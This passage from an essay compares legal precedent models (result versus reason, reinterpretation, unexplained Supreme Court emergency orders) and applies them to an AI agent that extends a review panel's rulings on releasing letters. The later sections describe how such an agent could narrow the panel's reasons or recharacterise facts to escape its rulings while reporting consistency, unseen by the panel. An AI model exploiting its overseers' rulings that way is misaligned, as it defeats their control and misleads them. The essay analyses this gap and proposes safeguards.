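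Voting on the grounds one at a time can produce a similar result. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager 2004) describes a three-judge court that must find both a contract and a breach to hold the defendant liable. One judge finds both, another finds only a contract, and the third finds only a breach. Two judges would therefore clear the defendant, but two find a contract and two find a breach, so the court's voting procedure determines who wins. Kornhauser and Sager note that this can happen in any group of three or more whose decision divides into at least two smaller ones.

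The result can be stranger with three grounds. Suppose the panel agrees to refuse a request only if the letters identify the third party and would damage her, and she has not consented.

| Panelist | Letters identify her | They would damage her | She has not consented | Panelist's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | Release |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | Release |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | No | Release |
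| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release |

All three panel members would release the letters. But if they vote separately on each ground for refusal, each ground passes two to one, and the panel refuses for a set of reasons that no member accepts.

These are serious problems for a group that must speak with one voice. Sunstein himself allows for modest reasons, since he thinks people can agree on a result and on "relatively narrow or low-level explanations for it", such as the idea that online services should treat children differently from adults. He objects to reasons that are too abstract. He blames *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which Justice Holmes upheld compulsory sterilization, on reasoning from the general public welfare without testing that principle against narrower ones that might explain the comparable cases. Schauer's point about breadth also favors lower-level reasons,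 because they commit people to less.

A panel can also publish its members' reasons separately. Judges in Britain have traditionally each given their own opinion, which leaves later lawyers the harder job of working out what a majority agreed on. An agent may do well out of this arrangement. Suppose the next father marked his letters private, they expose nobody, and his daughter doesn't need them for the estate. Ana's ground and Chloe's both apply, and Ben's does not, so the agent can expect a refusal by two votes to one. If only the third party's exposure is present, it can expect two votes for release. Three differing reasons allow that forecast, and a unanimous "refuse" does not. (The forecast assumes that each panelist would refuse on her or his own ground only, which the agent would have to check.)

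### Interpreting a reason

Reasons need interpretation, as bare verdicts do. In an example from Hart that Caputo retells, a father takes off his hat on entering a church and wants his son to learn from it. The son can't tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy. Telling him "Take your hat off in church" would settle that, but words can be unclear too, and the boy may still wonder whether the rule covers hoods or airport chapels.

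A court can state its reason clearly and still leave almost completely open which other cases that reason covers. In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), the California Supreme Court let a mother seek damages for the shock of seeing a car kill her child, reasoning that a driver could reasonably foresee such a shock. But a driver can also foresee shock to neighbours, friends and passers-by, and Justice Burke objected in dissent that the decision gave no guidance on where liability would stop. Stevens (2020), in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, holds that a precedent gives guidance only if its formulation makes clear enough which cases it applies to, meaning those where a later court must follow it or find a good reason to distinguish it. By that standard, foreseeability alone gave very little guidance. In 1989 the same court limited such claims to close relatives who were present and aware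 of the injury as it happened.

"They expose a living third party" has clearer central cases than foreseeability, but it also has borderline ones. A letter that mentions a neighbour's birthday hardly exposes her, and a company is a third party only in a sense. Still, the agent now has to ask only what counts as exposure, not whether the third party mattered at all. Hart's remedy for that kind of doubt was more cases. Caputo's 2024 paper describes his view that a word has a settled core and a disputed fringe, and that each ruling at the fringe gives later judges another decided case to compare new disputes with.

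### Judges' reasons and AI alignment

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo argues that reasons could show which similarities between cases matter, which a collection of cases doesn't do by itself. Judicial opinions explain why a society regards some situations as alike and others as different. His example is *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), which made it easier for private people than for public figures to sue for defamation. The opinion explains which facts about Gertz, a lawyer, made him a private figure. Later judges can compare other plaintiffs with him on those facts, which they couldn't do if they knew only the outcome.

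Caputo criticizes the case repositories of Feng and colleagues for varying only the factors that experts had named. He proposes having members of the public choose a principle such as fairness, using a language model to generate many applications of it, and asking people which applications fit and why. Their decisions and reasons would become fixed points from which a model could extrapolate. When people who chose different principles decide a case the same way, the model can work from an incompletely theorized agreement. This keeps Sunstein's benefit, because participants explain their own decisions without having to agree on a shared explanation.

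The scheme was untested when Caputo proposed it, and he acknowledges gaps. A language model tends to produce typical examples, so it may rarely generate cases at the edge of a word's meaning, where people's reasons would be most useful. It is also unclear how a model should proceed when participants really do disagree about values.

Schauer's argument suggests another gap. Participants who write a justification and leave have given information without committing to anything. Nobody asks them, as the friend asked the Oxfam donor, whether they accept the next case their reason covers. The model that generates the examples could add this step by generating the consequences of each participant's stated reason and showing them to her. She might then stand by the reason, narrow it, or abandon it.

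## Following the result and following the reason

A system needs an exact test of which new cases a reason decides if it is to show people what their stated reasons commit them to. Researchers in AI and law have two candidate tests. The result model uses only the facts and outcome of a past case, while the reason model also uses the reason the court gave. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond proposed the idea behind the reason model in 2005, and John Horty gave it mathematical form in 2011.

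### Two tests for a new case

Both models describe a decided case by its factors, as a triple

$$c = \langle X, R, s\rangle$$

Here *X* is the set of factors present, *s* is the outcome, and *R* is the reason, a set of factors from *X* that all count for *s*. The panel's refusal is the triple ⟨{f1, g1, g2}, {g2}, refuse⟩. The models take the factors and the reason as given, so they leave out disputes about the facts or what the opinion meant.

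Under the result model, a precedent binds only in cases at least as strong for the winning side. Write *X*ˢ for the factors in *X* that count for the outcome *s*, and *X*ˢ̄ for those that count against it. A new case *Y* must come out the same way as the precedent if

$$X^{s} \subseteq Y^{s} \quad\text{and}\quad Y^{\bar s} \subseteq X^{\bar s}$$

where ⊆ means "is a subset of". In words, the new case has every factor that helped the winner, and no opposing factor that was missing the first time. Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning. If a stranger asks for letters that the father marked private and that expose a living third party, the agent must refuse, because the panel refused even his next of kin. But suppose a daughter asks for letters that expose someone and that her father never marked (f1 and g2). This request lacks g1, so it is weaker for refusal than the panel's case, and the bare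 verdict doesn't settle it.

The reason model treats a ruling as a ranking. By refusing because of g2, the panel ranked g2 above everything that counted for release in that case. Formally, a case *c* ranks a reason *V* above an opposing reason *U* under this condition:

$$U <_c V \quad\text{if and only if}\quad U \subseteq X^{\bar s} \ \text{ and } \ R \subseteq V$$

So the panel's ruling gives {f1} < {g2} and {f1} < {g1, g2}, since adding a second ground for refusal cannot weaken the first. A later decision is permissible if the rankings it creates do not contradict those already on record.

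In the earlier case of the daughter with the unmarked letters, the agent would need a reason to release them, and the only one available is f1. Releasing them for that reason would rank {f1} above {g2}, but the panel has already ranked {g2} above {f1}. The agent must therefore refuse.

Prakken (2021), in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, proved that when the record is consistent, a shorter test gives the same answer as checking every possible reason against it. A precedent forces its outcome on a new case if the new case has every factor cited in the precedent's reason and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. The result model is the special case in which the reason cites every factor on the winning side, so a bare verdict works like an opinion that cites all of those factors.

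The equivalence also holds in reverse, since the panel's opinion settles exactly the requests that a bare refusal would have settled in a simpler case with only f1 and g2. In this formal sense, a reasoned opinion is a verdict on a case that has not come up, which is why it reaches further and why some lawyers distrust it. The legal realist Karl Llewellyn observed that a later court can narrow an opinion by insisting that judges may rule only on the dispute in front of them. If the panel can choose its cases, it can get the same reach with a bare refusal of the simpler request.

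Prakken's example comes from American trade-secrets law. In one precedent, the plaintiff won a case in which the defendant had obtained the secret by deceit and the plaintiff had taken security measures, even though the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. If the court gave only the outcome, a later plaintiff can rely on this precedent when she has both the deceit and the security measures on her side and nothing new against her. If the court had cited the deceit alone, she could rely on the precedent without having taken any security measures.

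Knowing the reasons for a past decision doesn't settle every new case. Prakken also considers a dispute in which the defendant bribed an employee and the product could be reverse-engineered. The precedent about deceit doesn't settle it under either model, because there was no deceit and the defendant has a new factor on his side.

### Counting the cases that each ruling settles

With f1 present and f2 absent, as in the panel's case, the two refusal factors allow four combinations. The verdict alone settles only the combination already decided, where both factors hold. The reason {g2} also settles the combination in which the letters expose someone but the father never marked them.

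To generalise, hold the opposing factors fixed, let the precedent have *n* factors for the winning side, and let the reason cite *k* of them. Those *n* factors can occur in 2ⁿ combinations. The result model settles one, the combination in which all *n* are present. The reason model requires only the *k* cited factors, and each of the others may be present or absent, so it settles

$$2^{\,n-k}$$

combinations. With six factors and one cited, that is 32 out of 64, against 1 for the bare verdict. Each additional factor in the reason halves the number, and a reason that cites all six is worth no more than the verdict. If the remaining factors vary as well, both counts grow by the same multiple, so the ratio between the models stays at 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

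These are kinds of case, and some hardly ever occur. If nearly every father who writes about living people also marks his letters private, requests with g2 and without g1 will be rare, and the panel's reason will change few decisions. The count also measures only how many combinations a ruling covers, not whether the ruling is right, so a reason that misstates why the panel ruled as it did can spread the error to all 32 combinations.

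### Distinguishing a precedent

In both models, a precedent does not bind when the new case has an opposing factor that the old one lacked. Suppose the daughter needs the letters for the estate, and they expose someone (f1, f2 and g2). The panel earlier ranked f1 below g2, but that case did not involve f2. The panel may now refuse again, or it may release the letters and cite f2, which lawyers call distinguishing the precedent. The choice of reason matters here too, because a release that cited only f1 would contradict the first ruling.

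If the panel does release the letters because of f2, the record gains the ranking {g2} < {f2}. From then on, the agent must release letters whenever the estate needs them and exposure is the only factor against release. Distinguishing thus gives the agent more guidance. The two rulings together even constrain a request in which all four factors hold. Either outcome remains open, but a refusal must rest on the father's mark, alone or together with the exposure, because the estate's needs already outrank exposure by itself.

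Many lawyers describe the same step as rewriting a rule, so that "refuse if the letters expose a living third party" becomes "refuse if they do, unless the estate needs them". One objection is that a rule cannot bind later courts if they may rewrite it. *Vertical precedents in formal models of precedential constraint* (Broughton, 2019) sets out the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's answer, which places two conditions on the change. It may only narrow the rule, and the narrowed rule must still justify the outcome in every past case where a court applied the original.

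### Graded facts

Many facts come in degrees, such as how much letters expose someone, and a model limited to yes-or-no factors loses that information. In *Reasoning with Dimensions and Magnitudes* (2019), Horty extended both models to dimensions, which are facts whose values range from better for one side to better for the other. With this extension, the two models require exactly the same decisions.

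The number of letters that expose the third party can serve as the scale. Suppose 40 letters exposed her in the panel's case, and the panel refused the request "because at least five letters expose her". A new request is identical except that 39 letters expose someone. The panel's reason covers it. But the agent can propose a reason for release, "because no more than 39 letters expose her". That reason did not hold in the first case, which had 40, so the panel never ranked anything above it. Releasing the letters therefore contradicts nothing on record, and the agent is free to do it.

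The trick works whenever a new case is weaker than the precedent on any scale, however slightly. If there are many precedents, the agent can find one such difference from each and cite them all together. A precedent then binds only in cases at least as strong on every scale, which is the test of the result model, so the panel's threshold of five has no effect.

Horty's first repair forbids a court to answer an applicable reason with another about the same scale. The panel's reason concerned how many letters expose the woman, so the agent cannot cite that number to justify releasing them and must find a different kind of reason. His second repair allows only reasons that meet some standard of acceptability, such as having a threshold at a salient value on the scale. A reason with a threshold of 39 letters would presumably fail. Horty proved that either repair restores the original reason model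 when ordinary yes-or-no cases are translated into dimensions.

Horty (2020), in *Modifying the reason model*, proposed a further change to keep the models distinct. Adam Rigoni had already offered a different account in *Representing dimensions within the reason model of precedent* (2018) because of the same collapse. Prakken objected that it is often hard to say which side a particular value favours, such as whether five exposing letters are a reason for refusal or for release. He suggested a model that needs only the direction in which a factor counts, so that more exposure always helps the case for refusal. It can express less than Horty's, but he thinks it would be easier to use.

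An agent can make the same mistake without using numbers. It could treat "the father did not mark them private" as a reason for release, adding a factor that the panel never considered. The absence of a factor sometimes counts for the other side, but often it is neutral. In trade-secrets law, evidence that the defendant bribed an employee helps the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe does not help the defendant. Most people never mark their letters, so the agent probably can't infer much from the missing mark about what this father wanted. It also may not be entitled to conclude that he made no mark just because it finds none in the files it can search.

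### Adding facts to an old reason

The models coincide again, even with yes-or-no factors, if later courts may change the reason for an earlier decision. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, calls this restrictive reinterpretation. In his example, a court holds that an airline discriminated by refusing to let a passenger bring a dog on board, and gives as its reason that the dog was an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash. A later court, faced with an assistance dog off its leash, says that the first decision rested on both facts and so does not apply.

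Real courts do this. Under the English doctrine of common employment, workers injured by a colleague could not hold their employer liable. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading the earlier cases as applying only to colleagues engaged in the same activity. Llewellyn described the extreme version, in which a court confines a precedent "to its particular facts".

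In the case of the letters, an agent that wants to release the unmarked ones can reinterpret the panel's reason {g2} as {g1, g2}, because the father's mark was also part of the first case. The panel's refusal still stands under the new reading, but that reading doesn't cover letters he never marked. In the case with six factors, adding one uncited factor to the reason cuts the settled combinations from 32 to 16, and adding all five leaves one. Mullins proves in general that if later courts reinterpret every precedent as narrowly as its facts allow, the reason model requires exactly the decisions that the result model requires.

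When the panel has ruled only once, adding the mark to the reason meets Raz's two conditions, because the rule becomes narrower and still justifies the first refusal. This helps explain why several writers, including Lamond, have treated reinterpretation as a form of distinguishing. Horty and Mullins disagree, and the rankings support their view. Distinguishing the panel's ruling because of f2 adds a ranking to the record, while reinterpreting its reason as {g1, g2} adds none and deletes {f1} < {g2}, leaving only {f1} < {g1, g2}.

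Horty concludes that reinterpretation is a form of overruling. Mullins calls it constrained overruling, because the court must keep the case's outcome and may add only facts that the case contained, whereas ordinary overruling discards the case altogether. Reinterpretation therefore gives at least as much protection as the result model, so a stranger who asks for marked letters that expose someone is still refused.

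### What survives the collapse

Mullins still accepts his own proof but defends the reason model. He first suggests limiting the power to reinterpret earlier rulings. Reinterpreting a ruling destroys part of it, so there are good grounds for giving this power only to courts that may also overrule. In a legal system that did so, the collapse would not affect the courts below them.

His second argument is that nobody can reinterpret a reason that was never given. Under the result model, a court that faces the unmarked letters can ignore the panel's refusal, whereas under the reason model the refusal applies on its face and the court must at least offer a new reading to avoid it. This difference is real, but it only requires the court to explain itself and does not settle the outcome.

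The third argument is about later cases. Suppose the panel refuses another daughter, again because of g2, but this time the father had asked for the letters to be destroyed and had not marked them. An agent can no longer explain both refusals by "exposed and marked private". It could add the mark to the first reason and the request for destruction to the second, but this would look opportunistic when the panel gave the same ground both times. The new reading fails in a version of the model that Mullins works out, where a court must reinterpret related cases together. Raz's second condition supports the same conclusion, since the narrowed rule would no longer justify a refusal in which the panel had applied the original.

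The effect builds up quickly under this version. Suppose each of five uncited factors appears in half of the later cases, independently of the others. After three more rulings on the same ground, an average of only 0.6 of the five will have been present in every case and so still be available for a narrower reading.

Mullins is reluctant to make this a strict requirement. He thinks it more plausible that a court is formally free to reinterpret each case separately, but that surrounding cases limit what it can justify without seeming unprincipled. This is a large concession, because stated reasons would then bind judges beyond the facts only to the extent that judges care about coherence and what other lawyers think of them. Lamond's view is similar in that he holds that the substance of a decision, rather than the wording of its ruling, binds later courts.

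### An agent that may read narrowly

People have begun to consider the model for AI systems outside the courts. Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, takes a step towards extending it beyond law. The long-term aim is to represent norms in a form that people can check and a machine can acquire automatically. Chroust (2025), in *From Cases to Decisions through ASP*, examines the strengths and weaknesses of Horty's version with dimensions for automated decisions.

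For such a system, the power to narrow a reason could matter more than the choice between the models. An agent with that power could release the unmarked letters and correctly report that its decision is consistent with every ruling on some permissible reading. The panel's written opinions would then protect it no better than bare verdicts. The informal pressure that Mullins relies on may also be missing. A judge who twists a precedent has to publish the result to colleagues and critics, but an agent may answer thousands of requests without anyone seeing how it interpreted the panel's opinions.

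Broughton's study of American courts offers a stricter arrangement. He argues that the freedom to narrow depends on whose precedent it is. A court may narrow its own earlier rules, more or less as Raz described, but a lower court that finds a higher court's rule applicable must follow it. It may not add even the kind of exception that ordinary distinguishing allows. An agent reading the panel's opinions resembles the lower court. The readings differ considerably in what the single ruling settles across the sixteen kinds of request:

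| How the agent reads the refusal | When it must refuse | Kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Result model, or the reason narrowed as far as possible | g1 and g2 hold, f2 does not | 2 |
| Reason model | g2 holds, f2 does not | 4 |
| Strict rule | g2 holds | 8 |

The strict reading prevents evasion, but in the four additional kinds of request it covers, the estate needs the letters, and the panel has never weighed that need against exposure. Refusing them all would extend the words of the opinion further than the panel's judgment. An agent that can send cases back to the panel would do better to follow the reason model, without any power to add facts to the reason, and refer these four kinds of request, which it could identify with the formal test. This only works if the panel's list of factors is complete, because a consideration that nobody has listed, such as the third party's consent, cannot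 trigger a referral.

Some freedom to interpret has to remain, because opinions are often unclear. The American law professor Richard Re, whom Mullins discusses, would let a court adopt a reading narrower than the best one only if the precedent is ambiguous. An agent could follow the same rule and record each narrow reading it adopts, so that the panel can reject it. The panel can also protect itself by ruling on the simple request that has only f1 and g2. If it refused that request, the agent would have no uncited fact to add in a narrower reading.

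None of this controls how the agent describes a case. Broughton points out that disputes do not arrive labelled with legal concepts, and that courts have many techniques for avoiding a precedent when they characterise the facts. The formal models start from facts already characterised. An agent barred from adding the father's mark to the panel's reason could still decide that a few lines about an old love affair do not "expose" the woman in them. Then g2 would be absent, and neither model would require a refusal.

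## Courts told to follow orders without reasons

When a court gives no reasons, later judges are left with the result model, under which a decision settles a new case only if that case is at least as strong for the winning side. Since 2025 the US Supreme Court has expected more of American judges, telling them to follow its short emergency orders in similar cases even though many of the orders contain no reasons. Two Justices have accused judges of defying these orders. These cases offer a rare chance to see how skilled readers extend verdicts that come with little or no reasoning, and whether the Court agreed with them.

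The orders come from the Court's emergency docket, which critics call the shadow docket. The Justices read full briefs, hear argument and publish long opinions in 50 to 80 cases a year. A party that cannot wait for this process may ask for a stay, which suspends a lower court's decision during the appeal. Stay requests get shorter briefs, usually no hearing, and often a one-paragraph answer. The Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026) cites a count of 30 requests from the second Trump administration between 20 January and 6 November 2025, compared with 19 in all four years of the Biden administration. The Court had granted 24 of the 30, and two were still pending.

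A bare "granted" could rest on many grounds. The Justices are supposed to ask whether the applicant will probably win in the end, who would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and what the public interest requires. The applicant may be likely to win because the law is on its side, or only because the plaintiffs had no right to sue or went to the wrong court.

### Thin reasons and no reasons

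The President dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board without giving a cause, although statutes allowed dismissal only for cause. The U.S. Supreme Court had upheld the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), and the lower courts put both officials back in their jobs. On 22 May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court stayed those decisions. The majority thought the government was likely to show that both boards "exercise considerable executive power", and it saw more risk in letting a dismissed officer keep working than in keeping out an officer who had been dismissed unlawfully. It did not decide whether either board fell within an exception in its precedents, and it did not mention *Humphrey's*. It said the Federal Reserve was different because of its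 unusual structure and history.

Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the majority had only restated the question, and that the Federal Reserve's independence rested on the same foundations as the labor board's. Christine Chabot, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *High Court Deals Blow to Agency Officials Fighting Trump Firings*, thought the order contained so little analysis that lower courts could still rule for the officials. But the order gave those courts a feature to look for, executive power, and an exception for the Federal Reserve. Exempting one agency by name suggests that the reasoning about executive power applies to ordinary agencies.

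In April 2025 Judge Brian Murphy, in Boston, barred the government from deporting people to countries not named in their removal orders unless it first gave them a chance to say they feared torture there. In May he found that the government had broken this injunction, and he set out procedures for a group of men it was holding in Djibouti on the way to South Sudan. On 23 June the Supreme Court stayed the April injunction without explanation. Judge Murphy announced the same day that his May order remained in force.

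The government asked the U.S. Supreme Court to clarify its stay in *Department of Homeland Security v. D. V. D.* (2025). On 3 July, the Court answered that a judge cannot enforce an injunction it has stayed. Justice Kagan agreed, although she had voted against the stay. The government had argued that the judge could not protect a whole class of people by injunction, that he had no jurisdiction over the individual claims, and that the migrants had no right to notice. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Court had adopted none of these arguments and was now blaming lower courts for "failing properly to divine" what it meant.

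The May order might not have survived even if the Court had given a reason in June, since the July answer rests on a general rule about stays. The lack of a reason mattered more for what the judge did next. He could still rule against the policy in some other form if the Court objected only to a classwide injunction, but not if it thought that migrants had no right to notice. In February 2026 he held the policy unlawful, and this time he declared the class's rights and set the policy aside instead of issuing an injunction. An appeals court agreed in September that migrants were not getting adequate notice, as ABC News' *Supreme Court rules Trump administration can continue rapidly deporting migrants* (2026) reports.

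On 29 September the Justices stayed that judgment too, again without reasons, and agreed to hear the case. Their *Order List* (2026) tells the parties to argue whether the judge had jurisdiction, whether he could grant this kind of classwide relief, and whether the policy is lawful. The government raised nearly the same three issues in 2025. After fifteen months and three government victories, the Court has still not said which of these issues persuaded the majority.

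### What counts as a like case

In July 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court stated its general position on interim orders in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), which arose after the President dismissed three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The majority said that such orders do not settle the merits but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". It said *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the case because the commission used executive power much as the labor board did and the cases did not otherwise differ in any relevant way.

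In *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents*, Vladeck, a law professor and a leading critic of the emergency docket, points out that the lower courts had read *Wilcox* and seen differences between it and the case before them. The trial judge had followed its weighing of harms when he refused the officials a temporary order, and ruled for them only in his final decision. An appeals judge, James Wynn, spent most of two pages explaining why *Wilcox* did not require a stay. Vladeck finds these distinctions plausible, and argues that a court that wants others to follow its orders must explain which differences matter.

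His argument is weaker for *Boyle*, because the safety commission plainly had the feature that *Wilcox* had named. It is much stronger for the seven stays that, by his count, the administration had won since 6 May with no explanation. For example, the Court might let the government cut off a grant without giving a reason. If the majority thought that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, the next plaintiffs may well have it. If it thought the cut was lawful, the next plaintiffs will lose whoever they are. A judge who sees only the outcome cannot tell whether the next case is like the first.

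Judge Edward Chen, in California, faced this problem within a single lawsuit. Venezuelans were challenging the government's decision to end their temporary protection from deportation. He ruled for them in March 2025, and in May the Supreme Court stayed his order in six sentences. García Hernández notes in *Orders without reasons* that only one of the six concerned the legal issue, and that it only preserved some later challenges. Chen read this as leaving him free to decide whether the government had followed the required procedure, and in September he held in a 69-page opinion that it had not.

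The government told the Justices there was "no need for speculation" about the May order, since they had evidently thought the government likely to win. In October the Justices stayed the new ruling too, because the arguments and the harms were generally the same. So the government's simple reading predicted the Court's decision better than the judge's careful one. But it predicted only that the same party would win the same dispute again, which doesn't require knowing why that party won the first time.

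On 21 August 2025, Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, accused a trial judge of defying an earlier emergency order about education grants. The case before the Court concerned nearly $800 million in cancelled grants from the National Institutes of Health. Lower court judges may disagree with the Court's decisions, he wrote, but "they are never free to defy them". The law professor Carolyn Shapiro replies in *The Supreme Court fails to apply its own precedent* that at least four other Justices in the same case disagreed with him about what the earlier order meant. Their disagreement makes it hard to call the trial judge's reading defiant.

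In that case, the trial judge had ordered the government to pay the grants and had also struck down the guidance behind the cancellations. Five Justices suspended the payments, and a different five left the ruling on the guidance in place. Only Justice Barrett voted for both results. The other eight would have treated the two parts alike, four for the government and four against it. Judges sometimes agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons, but here no majority supported even the combined result. A learner that took that result as the considered view of the Court would have learned a position that eight of its nine members rejected.

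### How much an unexplained order can bind

The Court had already dealt with an older kind of unexplained decision, the summary affirmance. It once had to accept many more appeals than it does now, and it decided a good number of them by affirming the lower court in a single line. In *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977), a trial court had struck down Maryland's early filing deadline for independent candidates, relying on a summary affirmance in a case about a similar Pennsylvania law. The Justices held that a summary affirmance approves the judgment but not the reasoning behind it, and that it binds lower courts only on the precise issues that the earlier case presented and had to decide.

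McFadden and Kapoor, in *A Response to The Foreshadow Docket*, make the fullest case for treating emergency orders as precedent, and they apply much the same rule to unexplained ones. McFadden is a federal trial judge and Kapoor a Justice Department lawyer, writing in their own names. They sort the orders by how much the Court explained:

- A grant with a majority opinion binds lower courts.
- A grant without one resembles a summary affirmance, so it binds only on findings the Court had to make in order to grant it.
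- An unexplained denial generally has no weight, because the Justices may simply have thought the case not worth their time.

Their argument for the top category is good. Appeals courts regularly cite opinions on preliminary injunctions as law, although those are provisional too. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a fully argued case, the Court discussed two emergency rulings as part of "our precedent". And an emergency order may be the Court's last word on a question, for instance if an election passes or a new president withdraws the policy. But nearly all their examples had opinions. Vladeck accepts these, and regards it as fairly uncontroversial that legal analysis in an opinion of the Court can bind.

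The main exception came in February 2021, when the Court partly blocked California's limits on indoor worship without a majority opinion. The three separate opinions on the majority's side largely addressed different points or reached different conclusions. Weeks later the Court held that this order had "clearly dictated" the result in a dispute over another government's rules. But Justice Alito said in a speech that September that a ruling on an emergency application "is not a precedent".

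Bert Huang, whom McFadden and Kapoor are answering, would give all these orders less force. They quote him as saying that an emergency ruling is a revisable guess about the future of the law, no more "the law" than a draft opinion. He thinks a judge deciding the merits should rely on existing precedent, whatever the Justices now seem to think, but a judge deciding whether to grant a similar stay should take the emergency ruling into account.

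In March 2026 more than 175 former judges joined the dispute. The administration had complained to the Supreme Court that lower courts were flouting the Court's unexplained orders. *Stare decisis amicus brief* (SoCal Appellate, 2026) reports the former judges' reply that such orders should not bind other district courts in different cases. On unexplained orders, their position is closer to McFadden and Kapoor's than the tone of the debate suggests. The Court could have granted the June 2025 deportation stay on any of the government's arguments, so it did not have to accept any particular one. Under the summary-affirmance test, the stay therefore decided almost nothing that could govern another case.

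Barrett defended brevity in a 2025 speech, saying that writing full opinions at this stage "risks a lock-in effect" when the case returns for a full hearing. This is Schauer's point that giving reasons commits the court that gives them. But a court that withholds reasons to avoid that commitment can't fairly expect other judges to act as if it had made one.

McFadden and Kapoor see one way around the difficulty in a September 2025 case about immigration raids in Los Angeles. The Supreme Court majority gave no reasons for its stay, but Justice Kavanaugh published a long explanation of his own vote. His explanation gives lower courts some evidence of why the government won, without committing the majority to any reasoning.

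### How the forecasts turned out

Some of these disputes have now reached final rulings, which show how well the emergency orders predicted the outcome. After *Wilcox*, a trial judge reinstated Rebecca Slaughter, whom the President had dismissed from the FTC. The appeals court in Washington refused a stay because *Humphrey's* was itself a case about an FTC commissioner. The Supreme Court granted one without explaining why, according to 6abc's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three for the President and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The majority relied on the FTC's executive power.

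On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, about a governor of the Federal Reserve. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court upheld her protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", a phrase that already appears in *Wilcox*. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let her argue her case. Either way, the two thin reasons in *Wilcox* held up well, since a judge who had looked for executive power and made an exception for the Federal Reserve would have reached the same result in both cases a year earlier.

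The appeals court's prediction was wrong but understandable. The Supreme Court has long told lower courts to follow a precedent that directly applies and leave overruling it to the Justices. Judges therefore had one instruction to obey *Humphrey's* and another to take guidance from *Wilcox*. In *Boyle*, Kavanaugh recognised the problem and wanted the Court to hear the case at once, because a stay alone could leave lower courts unsure whether the old precedent still stood.

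The outcomes of emergency orders have also predicted the Supreme Court's final decisions well, which is unsurprising because mostly the same justices vote both times. McFadden and Kapoor report that, outside death-penalty cases, a stay from the Court has predicted its final decision in virtually every case. In 2026 the Court ruled for the administration on temporary protection as well, by six votes to three, according to WVIA's *U.S. Supreme Court sides with Trump administration in third-country deportations* (2026). The same year it reversed a lower court in a Texas redistricting case "for the reasons set forth" in an emergency order from the previous December. Vladeck complains in *223. The Revealing Summary Reversal in LULAC* that the order had only two paragraphs of analysis.

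The exception that McFadden and Kapoor discuss is more instructive. In 2022 the Court stayed an order that Alabama redraw its congressional districts, and gave no reason. Anyone going by the outcome would have expected Alabama to win, but a year later the Court ruled against it. Kavanaugh, joined only by Alito, had written separately that the order came too close to an election, and that he was not necessarily questioning the lower court's view of the law. His opinion explained why the stay might not predict the final ruling.

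### A company that gets the reasons

Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, publishes the reasons for its decisions. Its outside members review some of the company's decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram or leave them up. Under the Board's charter, Meta must carry out the decision on the post in dispute. Where Meta finds identical content in a parallel context, it considers whether applying the decision there is technically and operationally feasible. The Board's wider policy advice does not bind the company.

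Meta's commitment is much narrower than the Board's reasons. In one of its first decisions, the Board overturned the removal of a Brazilian Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer, which an automated system had taken down for nudity, because Instagram's own rules allowed nudity that raised awareness of the disease. That reason applies to many pictures that nobody would call identical to the first. Yet the charter's promise covers only about as much as the result model would, and Meta itself judges which contexts are parallel. Meta therefore receives the Board's reasons but commits to little more than the outcome, whereas the Supreme Court asks lower courts to extend orders it has not explained.

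### Judges and trained models

The Supreme Court's orders are only a loose analogy for the bare verdicts that train an AI system, partly because the orders were never really bare. Judge Murphy had the government's briefs, a long dissent and decades of case law, so he could at least list the possible grounds for an order. A reward model gets two outputs and a label. A large language model trained on a lot of legal text might draw up a similar list, but standard preference training doesn't require it to.

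Judges also have views and duties of their own. A judge may read an order narrowly because it gives no reasons, or because the judge thinks the Court is wrong and welcomes the leeway that missing reasons leave. The 2025 cases don't show which explanation is right, and nobody ran the same disputes with full opinions for comparison. A model in training has no such leeway, because the label adjusts it directly.

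Tien and colleagues trained their robots' reward models on more than fifty thousand comparisons, while judges had only a few dozen orders, and those were a skewed sample. The government had won 24 of the 28 requests that the Court had decided in the count above, so the rule "the government wins" would have been right 86% of the time. Critics suspect that the Court's actual reason is close to this rule. Shapiro points out that the plaintiffs in the education case lost partly because they could keep their programmes running without the money, while in the health case being unable to do so counted against the plaintiffs because it meant they could never repay the money. These two statements are compatible, since the first concerns harm to the plaintiffs and the second harm to the government. Others reply that the administration selected strong cases to take to the Court. If so, the government's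 success is confounded with the strength of its cases, and the rule would fail on the weaker cases that it never appealed. The outcomes alone are consistent with both explanations.

Finally, the Justices could block extensions they disliked. Disputed readings came back to them within months, with lawyers on both sides explaining what had happened, and the Court could suspend a ruling before it had much effect. The panel in the letters case has no such review process. If its agent misreads a bare refusal and releases the next family's letters, an appeal cannot undo the release.

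## Experiments that train models on reasons

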